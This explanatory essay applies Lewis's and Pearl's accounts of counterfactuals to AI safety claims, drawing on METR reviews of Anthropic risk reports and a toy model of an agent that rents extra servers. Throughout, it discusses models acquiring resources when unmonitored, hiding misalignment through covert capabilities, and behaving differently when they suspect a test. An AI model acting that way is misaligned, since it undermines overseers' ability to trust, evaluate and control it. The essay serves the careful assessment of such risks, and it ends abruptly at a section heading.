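# Structural causal models and the meaning of counterfactual claims about AI behavior

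## What "would not acquire resources if able to" claims

A counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if something were different, such as "If the harbour had frozen, the ships would have waited offshore." Courts, historians and engineers depend on such claims, and so do people who assess artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An assessor may want to claim that a system would not acquire resources (money, computing power, login credentials) if it were able to. No log of the system's past conduct records what it would do in that situation, because it has not been able to acquire resources.

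There are two leading accounts of what makes a counterfactual true. In a theory published in 1973, the philosopher David Lewis judged a counterfactual by what happens in the possible situations most similar to the actual one. From the 1990s on, the computer scientist Judea Pearl used a structural causal model, which describes a system with one equation for each variable determined within it. He judged a counterfactual by changing an equation and working out the consequences. Either account can give a loose sentence about an AI system a definite truth value, but only after the person making the claim supplies several details that the sentence leaves out.

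### "Cannot" and "would not"

A system may never have acquired resources simply because it had no way to. It may have no account with a cloud provider, for example, or lack the skill to run a server. The claim that it would not acquire resources even if it could is a different claim. Both can be true of the same system, since an agent without a bank account may also be one that would leave the account alone if it had one. But evidence that a system cannot acquire resources is not evidence that it would choose not to if it could.

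In one recent case, an outside reviewer accepted a finding of "low risk" largely because of what the models could not do. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of catastrophic risk from its own systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part on misalignment, roughly a model's acting toward ends its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They described their review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version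 of the report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains arguments of both kinds. Claim 1, about ability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. Claim 3, about what the models tend to do, is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Claim 3 depends partly on Claim 1, because part of the case for it is that Anthropic has looked for severe misalignment and not found it, which is much weaker evidence if the models can hide it. The report lists among its limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities and propensities may change suddenly with scale.

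METR had reasoned this way before in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered two older models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning without the evaluations making this obvious, but considered this unlikely, citing experience with previous models and "the limited capabilities of Opus 4".

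An argument from inability is often better than a claim about what a model would do, because an assessor can set the model a task and see whether it succeeds (provided the model is not holding back). But the argument no longer works once models become capable enough. In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) described a benchmark on which agents recreate complex programs without access to the source code, and found that current agents could complete tasks of this kind that would take humans weeks. The report covers the question "Would AI agents attempt harmful actions?" under a separate heading. As evidence about what agents can do becomes less reassuring, safety arguments depend more on the answer to that question.

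Suppose a system has been in use for months and has never acquired a server that nobody asked for. This is some evidence that it would not acquire resources if able to, provided it had plenty of chances and passed them up. Without such chances, the record would look the same whatever the system was like.

Even a record that includes chances to acquire resources can mislead, for instance if the system behaves differently when observed. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR warned that evaluation awareness, a model's recognising or suspecting that it is being tested, may have weakened the results of the alignment assessment. METR also knew of some low-severity misaligned behaviors that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there were others. It still judged the risk of catastrophe very low, but acknowledged that it would have been less confident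 without several weeks of public deployment free of major incidents. Those weeks are evidence about the situations that came up in them, but their number doesn't show how many of those situations gave the model an unobserved chance to take something worth having.

Bad behavior is more informative than good behavior. A single case in which an agent could rent servers, had no instruction to do so, and rented them anyway refutes the unqualified claim that it would not acquire resources, at least for that agent in those circumstances. No number of runs in which the agent acquires nothing can establish the claim as conclusively.

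### The parts of the sentence

In the conditional "if the system were able to acquire resources, it would not", the antecedent (the "if" part) is that the system is able to acquire resources, and the consequent (the "would" part) is that it does not acquire them.

Counterfactual conditionals are easy to confuse with another kind of conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the difference with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is hard to deny, given that somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've" is a much bolder claim, and it is false if the killer acted alone and had no one to take his place. Suppose, similarly, that a company's cloud bill for last week is empty. Then "if the agent was able to rent servers last week, it did not" is safe, because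 the bill shows that nobody rented any. But the bill does not support "if the agent had been able to rent servers last week, it would not have." A safety report that replaces the first wording with the second makes a different claim without adding evidence.

The name "counterfactual" is slightly misleading because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the antecedent need not be false. An assessor who does not know whether an agent has a cloud account can sensibly ask what the agent would do if it had one, and the answer matters no less if the agent turns out to have had one all along.

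The "if" of elementary logic does not capture these claims, because "if P then Q" in that sense is true whenever P is false. For a system that is not able to rent servers, "if it is able to, it does not rent them" and "if it is able to, it rents them" are therefore both true. An assessor needs an account on which at most one of these is true, and which one depends on what the system is like.

One such account uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. There is a possible world in which Anthropic gave a certain Claude agent a company credit card last Tuesday, and another in which it gave the card to every agent it runs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), counterfactual analyses of causation became popular after Lewis's work, alongside the possible-world accounts of counterfactuals developed in the 1970s.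 On Lewis's view, the relevant worlds are those where the antecedent is true and that otherwise most resemble the actual world. So how an agent behaves in a world where it runs the national grid is probably irrelevant to what it would do with a credit card.

The other account uses a structural causal model, or SCM. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define one as a package of four things:

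- background variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- modelled variables, whose values the model determines;
- one function for each modelled variable, which gives its value from some of the other variables;
- a probability distribution over the background variables.

In a two-line model, for example, an agent's internet access might depend on a setting in its configuration file, and its downloads might depend on that access and on the user's request. The user's request is a background variable because nothing in the model determines it.

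An intervention, written do(X=x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. For example, an engineer intervenes on an agent's internet access by switching it on by hand, regardless of the setting in the configuration file. The definition assumes, as Bareinboim and colleagues state explicitly, that each mechanism stays the same unless someone intervenes on that mechanism.

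### A small model of an agent that could rent servers

A developer might offer an AI agent in two forms. In the restricted deployment, the agent has no permission to rent servers, and staff monitor it. In the trusted deployment, it has permission and nobody monitors it. The agent may be disposed to rent more servers than its task needs when it has permission and nobody is monitoring it. Five variables, each either 0 or 1, describe the situation.

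| Variable | Meaning of the value 1 | Equation or source | Value in the actual run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | the deployment is trusted (0: restricted) | the developer's decision | 0 |
| A | the agent has permission to rent servers | A = D | 0 |
| M | staff monitor the agent | M = 1 − D | 1 |
| G | the agent has the disposition to rent extra servers | background variable | 1, but nobody can see it |
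| Y | the agent rents extra servers | Y = A(1 − M)G | 0 |

The last equation is a product, so Y is 1 only when permission, absence of monitoring, and the disposition are all 1. In the actual run the product is 0 × 0 × 1 = 0, so the agent rents nothing.

D also has an equation, D = U, where the background variable U stands for whatever led the developer to choose one deployment or the other. Because D has an equation, we can intervene on it. In the actual run U is 0, and we can mostly leave it out.

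G stands for whatever features of the agent's trained network and instructions produce the renting when the other conditions hold, without assuming anything about desires or plans. Because G is a background variable, the model must also include p, the probability across runs that G is 1. G is 1 in the run shown in the table, but an assessor who sees only D, A, M and Y does not know that.

The model shows exactly why the quiet record is worth so little. In a restricted deployment A is 0, so Y is 0 whether or not the agent has the disposition:

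P(Y=0 | D=0, G=1) = P(Y=0 | D=0, G=0) = 1

Suppose that the developer's decision is independent of G. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent has the disposition, after an assessor has watched a restricted run in which it rented nothing, is

P(G=1 | D=0, Y=0) = (1 × p) / (1 × p + 1 × (1 − p)) = p

The restricted runs do not change the assessor's estimate of G, and ten thousand more would not change it either. This result depends on the assumption that D and G are independent. If a developer restricts the agents that looked worrying in earlier tests, D itself becomes evidence about G. That evidence comes from the earlier tests, however, and the agent's good conduct under restriction still adds nothing to it.

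This causal model is simpler than real cases, in which permission comes in degrees, monitoring is patchy, and the same agent may act differently on different runs of the same prompt. The equation for Y is also an assumption about how the agent works. Someone who thought monitoring made no difference would write Y = AG instead, and choosing between the two equations would require evidence.

### Three rungs

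Questions about such a model fall into three classes, which Pearl arranged as the rungs of a ladder. Bareinboim and colleagues match them with seeing, doing and imagining.

| Rung | General form | Example in the server model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people observe | P(y \| x) | Among logged runs where the agent had permission, in what share did it rent extra servers? |
| What happens under intervention | P(y \| do(x)) | If engineers grant permission by hand in the next thousand runs, in what share will the agent rent extra servers? |
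| What would have happened in a case that went otherwise | P(yₓ \| x′, y′) | In this run the agent had no permission and rented nothing. Would it have rented extra servers with permission? |

In the third formula, yₓ is the value Y would have had under do(X=x), while x′ and y′ are the values X and Y actually had. The formula combines two courses of events that cannot both occur, which makes the third rung odd but also well suited to questions of regret, blame and credit. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, whether aspirin will cure a headache is a second-rung question, while whether the aspirin was what stopped it is a third-rung question.

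The server model illustrates the difference between observing and intervening. In the developer's logs, D determines both permission and monitoring, so every run with permission is a run without monitoring. A frequency taken from those runs reflects both conditions together. Engineers who grant permission by hand replace the equation A = D but leave M = 1 − D unchanged, so they create runs with both permission and monitoring, which the logs do not contain. Data from one rung of the ladder almost never determine the answers on a higher one, so moving up also requires assumptions.

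### What the claim leaves open

Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, calls AI companies' safety claims "far too high-level and imprecise to cleanly 'verify' or 'disprove'" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and she recommends much more concrete evidence, published in enough detail for outsiders to judge it. That seems right, but the claim being tested also has to be definite, and "it would not acquire resources if able to" is not yet definite. Anyone who asserts it of the agent in the table has to settle five matters in order, because each answer shapes the next question.

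1. A semantics. The claim may be about the possible worlds most similar to the actual one, or about the result of an intervention in a structural causal model.

2. An antecedent. "Able to" could mean that the agent has permission (A=1) or that it is in a trusted deployment (D=1). It could also mean a skill, for which the model has no variable at all.

3. What to hold fixed. In the actual run staff were monitoring the agent. If the agent has permission in the imagined case, someone must decide whether the monitoring stays, or whether the permission arrived by way of a different deployment decision that ended the monitoring as well.

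4. The rung. "The system" may refer to a product that many customers run, in which case the claim concerns a rate over many runs. Or the claim may be about the one run in the table, with whatever value G had in it.

5. The evidence. Only at this point can anybody tell which observations bear on the claim. A staged test in which engineers switch A to 1 and keep watching is good evidence if the antecedent is permission with the monitoring left on. For a claim about trusted deployments, where nobody watches, it is much weaker.

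## Truth in the closest possible worlds

Lewis's 1973 closest-world semantics judges a counterfactual by the worlds most similar to ours among those where its antecedent is true. Robert Stalnaker published a closely related theory in 1968. Each theory's truth conditions can be stated in a line, but it is much harder to say what counts as similar, or what the theories imply about systems that act partly at random.

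### Two truth conditions

Stalnaker started from a remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey about how people argue over an "if". They add the antecedent hypothetically to what they already believe, and then argue about the consequent on that basis. To turn this into an account of truth, Stalnaker replaced the stock of beliefs with a possible world. His selection function f takes a world w and an antecedent A, and returns one world f(w, A), the world most like w among those where A is true. Alan Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), sets his condition beside Lewis's. With A □→ C for "if A were the case, C would be the case", Stalnaker's condition is:

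A □→ C is true at w if and only if C is true at f(w, A).

Lewis's is:

A □→ C is true at w if and only if some world where A and C are both true is more similar to w than any world where A is true and C is false.

Both count the conditional as true when A is impossible, meaning that A holds in no possible world. A is not impossible in this sense merely because an agent lacks an account or a skill.

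Lewis avoided the phrase "the most similar world" in his clause because he doubted that there is always exactly one. If we suppose that Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, a world where both composers are French and a world where both are Italian seem equally close to ours. Stalnaker's 1968 theory requires selecting one of these worlds, so either "they would both have been French" or "they would both have been Italian" is true, whereas on Lewis's theory both are false. In 1981 Stalnaker moved some way toward Lewis by treating the choice between tied worlds as arbitrary, and a conditional as indeterminate when its truth depends on that choice.

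Lewis also thought there might be no closest world. If a run of the agent had lasted more than an hour, an hour and a minute would be closer to the truth than an hour and two minutes, an hour and a second would be closer still, and so on without end. Hájek argues that Lewis should not have allowed such cases, because they lead to contradictions. The run would have exceeded an hour, but by less than every fraction of a second. The dispute doesn't affect the server model, because its variables take only two values each. In that model, Lewis's condition reduces to C being true at all the closest worlds where A is true.

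### Adding to the antecedent

An older and simpler proposal is that a counterfactual is a strict conditional. On that view "if A, would C" is true when C holds in every A-world within some fixed range of possibilities, with no ordering by similarity. The trouble with it shows up when someone adds detail to the antecedent. Nelson Goodman noticed in 1947 that a match which would have lit if struck would not have lit if struck in a room without oxygen. Lewis built longer sequences in which each addition reverses the verdict, and the agent in the server model supplies one:

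- If the agent had had permission, it would not have rented extra servers.
- If the agent had had permission and nobody had been monitoring it, it would have rented extra servers.
- If the agent had had permission, nobody had been monitoring it, and it had lacked the disposition, it would not have rented extra servers.

Suppose the closest worlds where the agent has permission are worlds where staff still monitor it. Then all three sentences are true under the equation Y = A(1 − M)G, since the products are 1 × 0 × 1 = 0, 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, in that order. The sentences are therefore consistent with one another.

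The strict conditional cannot accommodate this. If the first sentence is true, no world in the fixed range contains both permission and renting. The second sentence could then be true only if the range contained no world with permission and without monitoring, and a trusted deployment is exactly such a world. Lewis's account avoids the problem because the relevant worlds change with the antecedent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he pictured the worlds as nested spheres around the actual one, less and less similar as one moves outward. The nearest worlds with permission may lie in an inner sphere, and the nearest worlds with permission and no monitoring further out. (Present-day defenders of the strict conditional reply that the range of worlds shifts as the conversation goes on.)

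An assessor who establishes what an AI would do with permission has not shown what it would do with permission and no monitoring, even though the second condition is a special case of the first. The counterfactual about permission covers only the closest possible worlds in which the AI has permission, and the AI may be monitored in all of them.

Hájek points out that this logic doesn't depend on what similarity is, since any ordering of worlds would produce it, including an ordering by size, beauty or smelliness. But to find out whether a particular counterfactual is true, we have to say what makes one world closer than another.

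### The Nixon objection and Lewis's ranking

Early readers took "similar" in its everyday sense, and in 1975 Kit Fine showed that this gives wrong answers. It seems true, or is at least easy to imagine as true, that if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where he presses the button and the mechanism fails is far more like ours than a world where the missiles launch. The everyday sense of similarity therefore implies that pressing the button would not have caused a holocaust.

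The objection matters for claims about AI because everyday similarity favors reassuring answers. Whenever no harm has occurred in the actual world, the worlds where the antecedent is true and no harm follows resemble it more than those where harm does follow. If this resemblance determined whether a counterfactual is true, almost any untested system could count as one that would do no harm.

Lewis's reply, in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), was that everyday similarity is the wrong relation. He ranked what matters, in this order:

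1. avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature;
2. making the region of space and time in which particular facts match ours perfectly as large as possible;
3. avoiding small, local violations of law;
4. approximate match of particular facts, which counts for little or nothing.

The third item ranks so low because determinism creates a difficulty. Jonathan Bennett explains in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* that if two worlds obey the same deterministic laws and differ at one time, they differ at every earlier time. A world where Nixon presses the button and no actual law is broken would therefore differ from ours at every earlier time. Lewis preferred to keep the past and allow a small miracle, a local event that breaks an actual law, shortly before the antecedent comes true. For example, a few neurons fire differently in Nixon's head, and everything afterward follows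 the actual laws.

If the mechanism works, pressing the button leads by law to the holocaust. A second small miracle could stop the signal, but the resulting world would match the actual one only approximately, because pressing the button leaves traces. A perfect match would require removing all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on counterfactual theories of causation illustrates this with Gretta, who cracks an egg at eight o'clock. One small miracle just beforehand could stop her. But for everything soon afterwards to still match the actual world, there would have to be an egg in the pan, a shell in the bin, egg on her fingers and a memory of cracking it, all without the usual cause. That would take a large and varied miracle, which the first item on the list rules out.

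Lewis's ranking gives the right answer about Nixon, but this is weak evidence for the ranking, since he drew it up largely in response to that case. Hájek finds its four items oddly disunified and notes that philosophers do not use this ranking when they appeal to similarity elsewhere.

### Two ways for the agent to get permission

Lewis's laws are laws of nature, but the equation A = D in the server model is only a rule that the developer's software follows. To apply the ranking, we have to treat the model's equations as laws. Three worlds in which A is 1 are then worth comparing.

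| World | D | A | M | G | Y | Equation broken | Perfect match with the actual run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual run | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none | complete |
| Miracle at the permission | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A = D | until the agent gets permission |
| Miracle at the decision | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | D = U | until the developer decides |
| No miracle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | none | none |

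In the last row U is 1, so the developer had different reasons all along. If the laws are deterministic, the world must also have been different at every earlier time.

No row contains a large violation of law, so Lewis's first criterion does not separate the worlds. His second criterion favors the world with the longest stretch of perfect match with the actual world. The closest world is therefore the one with the miracle at the permission (such as a stray change in a permissions file), because that miracle comes latest. Staff are still monitoring the agent in that world, and Y is 1 × 0 × 1 = 0. The claim "if the agent had had permission, it would not have rented extra servers" is therefore true.

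Swapping the second and third criteria makes avoiding even small violations matter more than matching the past, so the world with no miracle becomes the closest. In that world, the permission came with a trusted deployment, nobody is watching, and Y is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, so the claim is false. This is a backtracking reading, on which the antecedent came about through different earlier causes. Lewis excluded such readings when he used counterfactuals to analyse causation. His own ranking gives a result much like that of intervening on A, and there are theorems about how far the resemblance goes.

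The agent has the disposition in every row. The reassuring claim is still true on Lewis's ranking, but only because of the monitoring. Someone who read the claim in a safety report as a description of the agent's character would be badly misled.

The second criterion creates another problem. Hájek did not click his fingers at any time last year, and he considers what would have happened if he had. The later the click, the longer the world matches ours beforehand, so by Lewis's ranking he would have clicked at the stroke of midnight on New Year's Eve. That is absurdly specific, and in the agent's case this kind of result is also dangerous. If the antecedent is only that the agent gets permission at some point during a one-hour run, the closest worlds are those where permission arrives in the last instant, too late to rent anything. "It would not have rented extra servers" is then true even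 of an unwatched agent that would rent them at the first opportunity.

An assessor can avoid this by stating the time in the antecedent, as in "if the agent had had permission from the start of the run". One could also loosen the criterion. Hájek observes that earlier in the same paper Lewis wrote only that "a lot of" perfect match is worth a small miracle, which does not require as much perfect match as possible.

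### Agents that act partly at random

Lewis designed the ranking for deterministic worlds. An agent built on a language model draws each token, a word or piece of a word, at random from a probability distribution. Unless the developer cuts off the least likely tokens, every token has some chance, and so does almost any action the agent has the tools to carry out. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of renting extra servers in a given run when it has permission and staff are watching. The equation for Y rounds this chance to zero.

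Lewis held that "would" and "might" are duals. A □→ C is equivalent to ¬(A ◇→ ¬C), where ◇→ means "if ... were the case, ... might be the case". If the agent had had permission, it might have rented extra servers, since there was a chance of it. It is therefore false that, with permission, it would not have rented them. This argument relies only on the chance being above zero, and it applies equally to the safest system anyone has built.

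Hájek defends the claim in the title of *Most Counterfactuals are False* (2014). His first case is a coin that nobody ever tosses. If tossing it is a chancy process, he argues, there is no fact about how it would have landed, so "it would have landed heads" is false. The same holds for a heavily biased coin, because even a bias of a million to one leaves the result to chance. Most everyday counterfactuals have consequents that are chancy in this way. Even "if I were to jump, I would come down" is false, in his view, because quantum mechanics allows a minute chance that I would not.

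The natural response is that a chance of one in a million is as good as none, so whatever is likely enough would happen. Hájek's argument against this carries over directly to deployed agents. Imagine 100 million runs with permission and monitoring, independent of one another. In the first run the chance of no extra renting is 0.999999, so by this principle the agent would not rent. The same goes for the second run, the third and all the rest. Stalnaker's and Lewis's logics both allow us to join these conclusions (Hájek calls the rule agglomeration), which gives: in 100 million runs, the agent would never rent extra servers. But the probability of that is

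0.999999^100,000,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴

and the expected number of runs with extra renting is 100. By the very same principle, then, there would be at least one. The principle contradicts itself, and raising the threshold for "likely enough" only means imagining more runs. One could give up agglomeration instead, but that is hard to accept. If C would be the case and E would be the case under the same supposition, surely both would be.

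A defender of "would not" may point out that a computer's random numbers usually come from a deterministic procedure started from a seed, so nothing in the run is truly chancy. Hájek has a separate argument for deterministic worlds. Picture a fragile glass with one small tough spot on its base. He says it is false that the glass would break if struck, because it might be struck on that spot. Similarly, "if the agent had had permission" doesn't specify the seed or the exact wording of the task, and some combination of the two may lead to renting. This argument is less secure than the one from chance. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Paper on unspecific antecedents*, argues that a chance-based account like Hájek's cannot explain how people interpret such loosely specified antecedents. He hints at a different explanation, based on how listeners reason about a speaker's choice of words, and suggests it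 might somewhat weaken the case for scepticism.

### Replies to Hájek

Stalnaker's theory supports the principle of conditional excluded middle: either A □→ C or A □→ ¬C. This is because the theory selects one world, in which the agent either rents or doesn't. "Might" then needs another meaning. Keith DeRose, developing Stalnaker's work, proposes that "it might have rented" means that, for all we know, it would have. "It might have" and "it would not have" can then both be true, though it is odd to assert them together. Hájek replies that, on this view, nobody can know the "would not" claim while the "might" claim is true, so nobody can properly assert it. This is a serious problem for a safety report, because its claims are supposed to be known.

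It is also unclear what would make one world the selected one. If the choice is arbitrary, Stalnaker's 1981 version makes the claim indeterminate, and an indeterminate claim is no more useful to an assessor than a false one. Some philosophers accept basic facts about how unperformed chancy processes would have come out, a view that Hájek sets out and rejects in *Contra counterfactism*. Even if there are such facts, it is hard to see how a test could reveal one, because a new run produces a new random draw.

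Lewis's own remedy, added in 1986, was the quasi-miracle, an event that breaks no law but is such a remarkable coincidence that it makes a world less similar to ours. He needed it because, in a chancy world, luck alone could erase every trace of Nixon's button press. He said that an event must be more than improbable to count, and that the outcomes must seem to conspire to produce a pattern. This may cover some of the agent's possible misdeeds, such as renting a server, if that required a long series of very unlikely tokens that happened to spell out a valid order. But it doesn't cover cases where one unlikely token early in the run sets the agent on a course that it then follows quite predictably, because these involve no remarkable coincidence.

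Hájek objects that whether an outcome is "remarkable" depends on what people happen to find surprising. He also shows that the idea leads to the gambler's fallacy, which treats past tosses as affecting the next one. Suppose 20 heads in a row would be a quasi-miracle and 19 would not. Then if a fair coin were to land heads 19 times, it would not land heads on the next toss.

Without quasi-miracles, chance brings back Fine's problem in a new form. Hájek imagines a coin wired to a doomsday machine that ends the world if the coin lands tails and does nothing much if it lands heads. Either outcome can occur without a miracle. If approximate similarity counts even slightly, the heads-world is closer to the actual world, so the coin "would have landed heads", however strongly it is biased toward tails. The agent's renting and not renting are related in the same way. Lewis wrote that approximate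 similarity is of "little or no" importance, but for a chancy agent it should have none, to avoid this result.

Others hold that the truth of a counterfactual depends on context. "If I were to jump, I would come down" is true in ordinary conversation, but false once someone raises quantum mechanics. Hájek replies that there was always a chance of not coming down, whether or not anyone was attending to it. Even if he is wrong about ordinary talk, the context-dependent view helps an assessor little, because an assessor's job is to attend to rare failures.

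### Putting the chance into the claim

Hájek thinks people can keep using counterfactuals. A false one is often acceptable, in his view, because a closely related one is true. For example, it may be false that he would land if he jumped, but true that his chance of landing would be 0.97 or more. Treating a very high chance as certainty is usually a harmless rounding error, but it is less harmless for a product that runs millions of times a day.

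Lewis himself had used conditionals of this form in his account of causes that only raise the chance of their effects. Applied to the agent, the claim becomes that if it had had permission from the start of the run, with staff monitoring it, the chance of its renting extra servers in that run would have been at most ε. A single run with extra renting does not refute this claim, and the existence of a small chance no longer makes it false. The claim also gives a bound for many runs, which "it would not" does not. If the chance is at most ε in each of n runs, the chance of extra renting in at least one of them is at most nε. If ε is one in a million, this bound is one in a thousand over 1,000 runs, but over 100 million runs nε is 100, so the bound excludes nothing.

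The bound has to hold for the antecedent as stated. Hájek warns that an antecedent may be too imprecise to fix a single chance, and an agent's chance of renting can vary greatly with its task and tools. The assessor must either name a class of tasks and bound the chance for the worst of them, or say how often each kind of task comes up and bound the average chance.

A probability bound does not determine which worlds are closest, either. In the server model, the bound of one in a million may be correct for the world where a small miracle grants permission and the monitoring continues. In the world where permission came with a trusted deployment, the agent has the same disposition but nobody is watching, so the chance of extra renting is close to 1. Hájek (2025) proposes replacing similarity with the conditional chance of the consequent given the antecedent. Anyone who adopts this proposal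 still has to decide whether to condition on the monitoring too.

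## Truth by intervention in a structural causal model

On Pearl's account, we determine whether a counterfactual is true by changing one equation and solving the rest, without having to rank possible worlds. For the server model, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. It is harder to decide which variables the model should contain and which real-world acts count as changing one of its equations.

### Abduction, action and prediction

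Suppose first that we know the values of all the background variables, and call this setting u. The equations then fix every modelled variable, both as things are and under any intervention. Let Yₓ(u) be the value of Y when the background setting is u and the constant x has replaced the equation for X. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, state Pearl's truth condition in these terms:

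"If X had been x, Y would have been y" is true in setting u if and only if Yₓ(u) = y.

The background setting is the same in the actual case and the imagined one. In a model without loops, replacing the equation for X also leaves unchanged every variable that does not depend on X, including X's causes. Pearl described this as a "minimal change of mechanisms" and meant it to replace Lewis's small miracles.

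We rarely know u, so the full procedure has three steps:

1. Abduction: use what happened to update the probabilities of the background settings.
2. Action: replace the equation for the antecedent variable with a constant.
3. Prediction: solve the changed equations in each background setting, and weight the results by the updated probabilities.

With e for the evidence about what happened, the formula is

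P(Yₓ = y | e) = Σᵤ P(u | e) · 1[Yₓ(u) = y]

The last factor is 1 when the equality in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the total updated probability of the settings in which the counterfactual is true.

In an example from von Kügelgen and colleagues, R is pure noise, S is R plus its own noise term, and T is the sum of R, S and a third noise term. The noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone observes R = 1, S = 2 and T = 2, and asks what T would have been if S had been 3. The first step, abduction, infers from the observed values that the three noise terms were 1, 1 and −1. Setting S to 3 leaves R at 1 and T's noise term at −1, so T would have been 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

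Questions on the other two rungs of Pearl's ladder have different answers. Among cases where S happens to be 3, T averages 4.5, because a high S tends to go with a high R. If someone sets S to 3 in new cases, T averages 3 but varies from case to case with the noise.

### The verdict on the restricted agent

In the actual run of the server model, U is 0 and G is 1. For anyone who knew both values there would be nothing to infer. The action do(A=1) replaces A = D with A = 1, and the rest is substitution:

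D = U = 0

A = 1

M = 1 − D = 1

Y = A(1 − M)G = 1 × 0 × 1 = 0

So "if the agent had had permission, it would not have rented extra servers" is true. The deployment stays restricted because D does not depend on A, and staff keep watching because M depends on D. We did not have to judge whether a world with monitoring is more like ours than a world without it.

An assessor who cannot see G might start with a probability of 1/2 that it is 1. Abduction from a quiet restricted run leaves that probability unchanged, as Bayes' rule showed earlier. Under do(A=1), Y is 0 whether G is 0 or 1, so the probability that the claim is true is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The assessor can therefore be certain of the claim while still assigning a probability of 1/2 to the agent having the disposition. If the antecedent is instead permission without monitoring, do(A=1, M=0), then Y equals G, and the probability of extra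 renting is 1/2.

Observing Y = 0 is more informative when the assessor doesn't know which deployment it came from. If the developer chooses each deployment half the time, independently of G, there are four equally likely background settings.

| U | G | Probability | Y as things are | Y under do(A=1) | Y under do(A=1, M=0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
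| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Learning that Y was 0 rules out the bottom row and leaves each of the others with probability 1/3. The probability that the agent has the disposition falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The whole drop comes from the possibility that the deployment was trusted, in which case an agent with the disposition would have rented. If the assessor then learns that the deployment was restricted, the probability returns to 1/2, and if the assessor learns that it was trusted, the probability falls to 0.

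The same table shows how abduction changes the probabilities. In a fresh run, the probability of extra renting under do(A=1) is 1/4. For a run in which the agent rented nothing extra, the probability that it would have rented extra with permission is 0, because the only setting that leads to extra renting under do(A=1) is one in which the agent did so even without the intervention. If the intervention also removes monitoring, the probabilities are 1/2 for a fresh run and 1/3 for a run in which the agent rented nothing extra.

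### What the procedure takes for granted

The prediction step assumes that changing the equation for A leaves the equations for M and Y unchanged, a property Gallow calls modularity in *A Theory of Structural Determination*. He points out that many ways of setting a variable are not interventions on it. Suppose a digital scale's reading depends on the force a person exerts on it. Lifting the person off makes the scale read zero, but this is not an intervention on the reading, because it works through the dependence that such an intervention is supposed to cut. Keeping the person off by putting a dead five-pound rat on the scale changes the force the person exerts, but this is not an intervention on that force, because it also changes how the reading depends on it.

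Both mistakes are easy to make with the agent. Persuading the developer to choose the trusted deployment would give the agent permission through D, so it is not an intervention on A. An engineer might grant permission by adding a notice to the agent's instructions. If its wording makes the agent more cautious or more eager, the engineer has changed the equation for Y as well as the value of A, and the result does not show the effect of permission alone.

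A hidden link can also run through the monitoring. Suppose the monitoring software switches itself off whenever the agent has permission, so the correct equation is M = 1 − A instead of M = 1 − D. In every ordinary run A equals D, so the two equations fit the developer's logs equally well. But with M = 1 − A, do(A=1) gives M = 0 and Y = 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, so the reassuring claim is false. More logs of the same kind would not show which equation is correct, so somebody has to read the monitoring code, or grant permission by hand and see whether the monitoring stays on.

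The variables must also be suitable. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, gives three conditions that philosophers working with these models generally accept: a variable's values must exclude one another, they must cover all the cases, and different variables must stand for distinct things, so that no intervention describes something impossible. D meets the third condition only if it stands for the developer's decision. If "trusted deployment" simply meant permission without monitoring, D = 1 would be the same fact as A = 1 together with M = 0, and do(A=1, M=0) in a restricted deployment would be a contradiction.

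Meeting these conditions is not enough if a single value covers acts with different effects. Permission to rent one small server and permission to rent without limit both count as A = 1, yet the agent may respond to them differently. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the problem with a stylised model in which the average heart disease score equals twice LDL cholesterol minus HDL cholesterol. Raising total cholesterol by one unit raises the average score by 2 if the increase is in LDL, but lowers it by 1 if the increase is in HDL. A model that contains only total cholesterol, fitted to observational data, predicts a rise of 1/2, which is wrong in both cases. "If total cholesterol had been one unit higher" therefore does not specify a single change, and "if the agent had been able to rent servers" may not either.

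### A model without the monitoring

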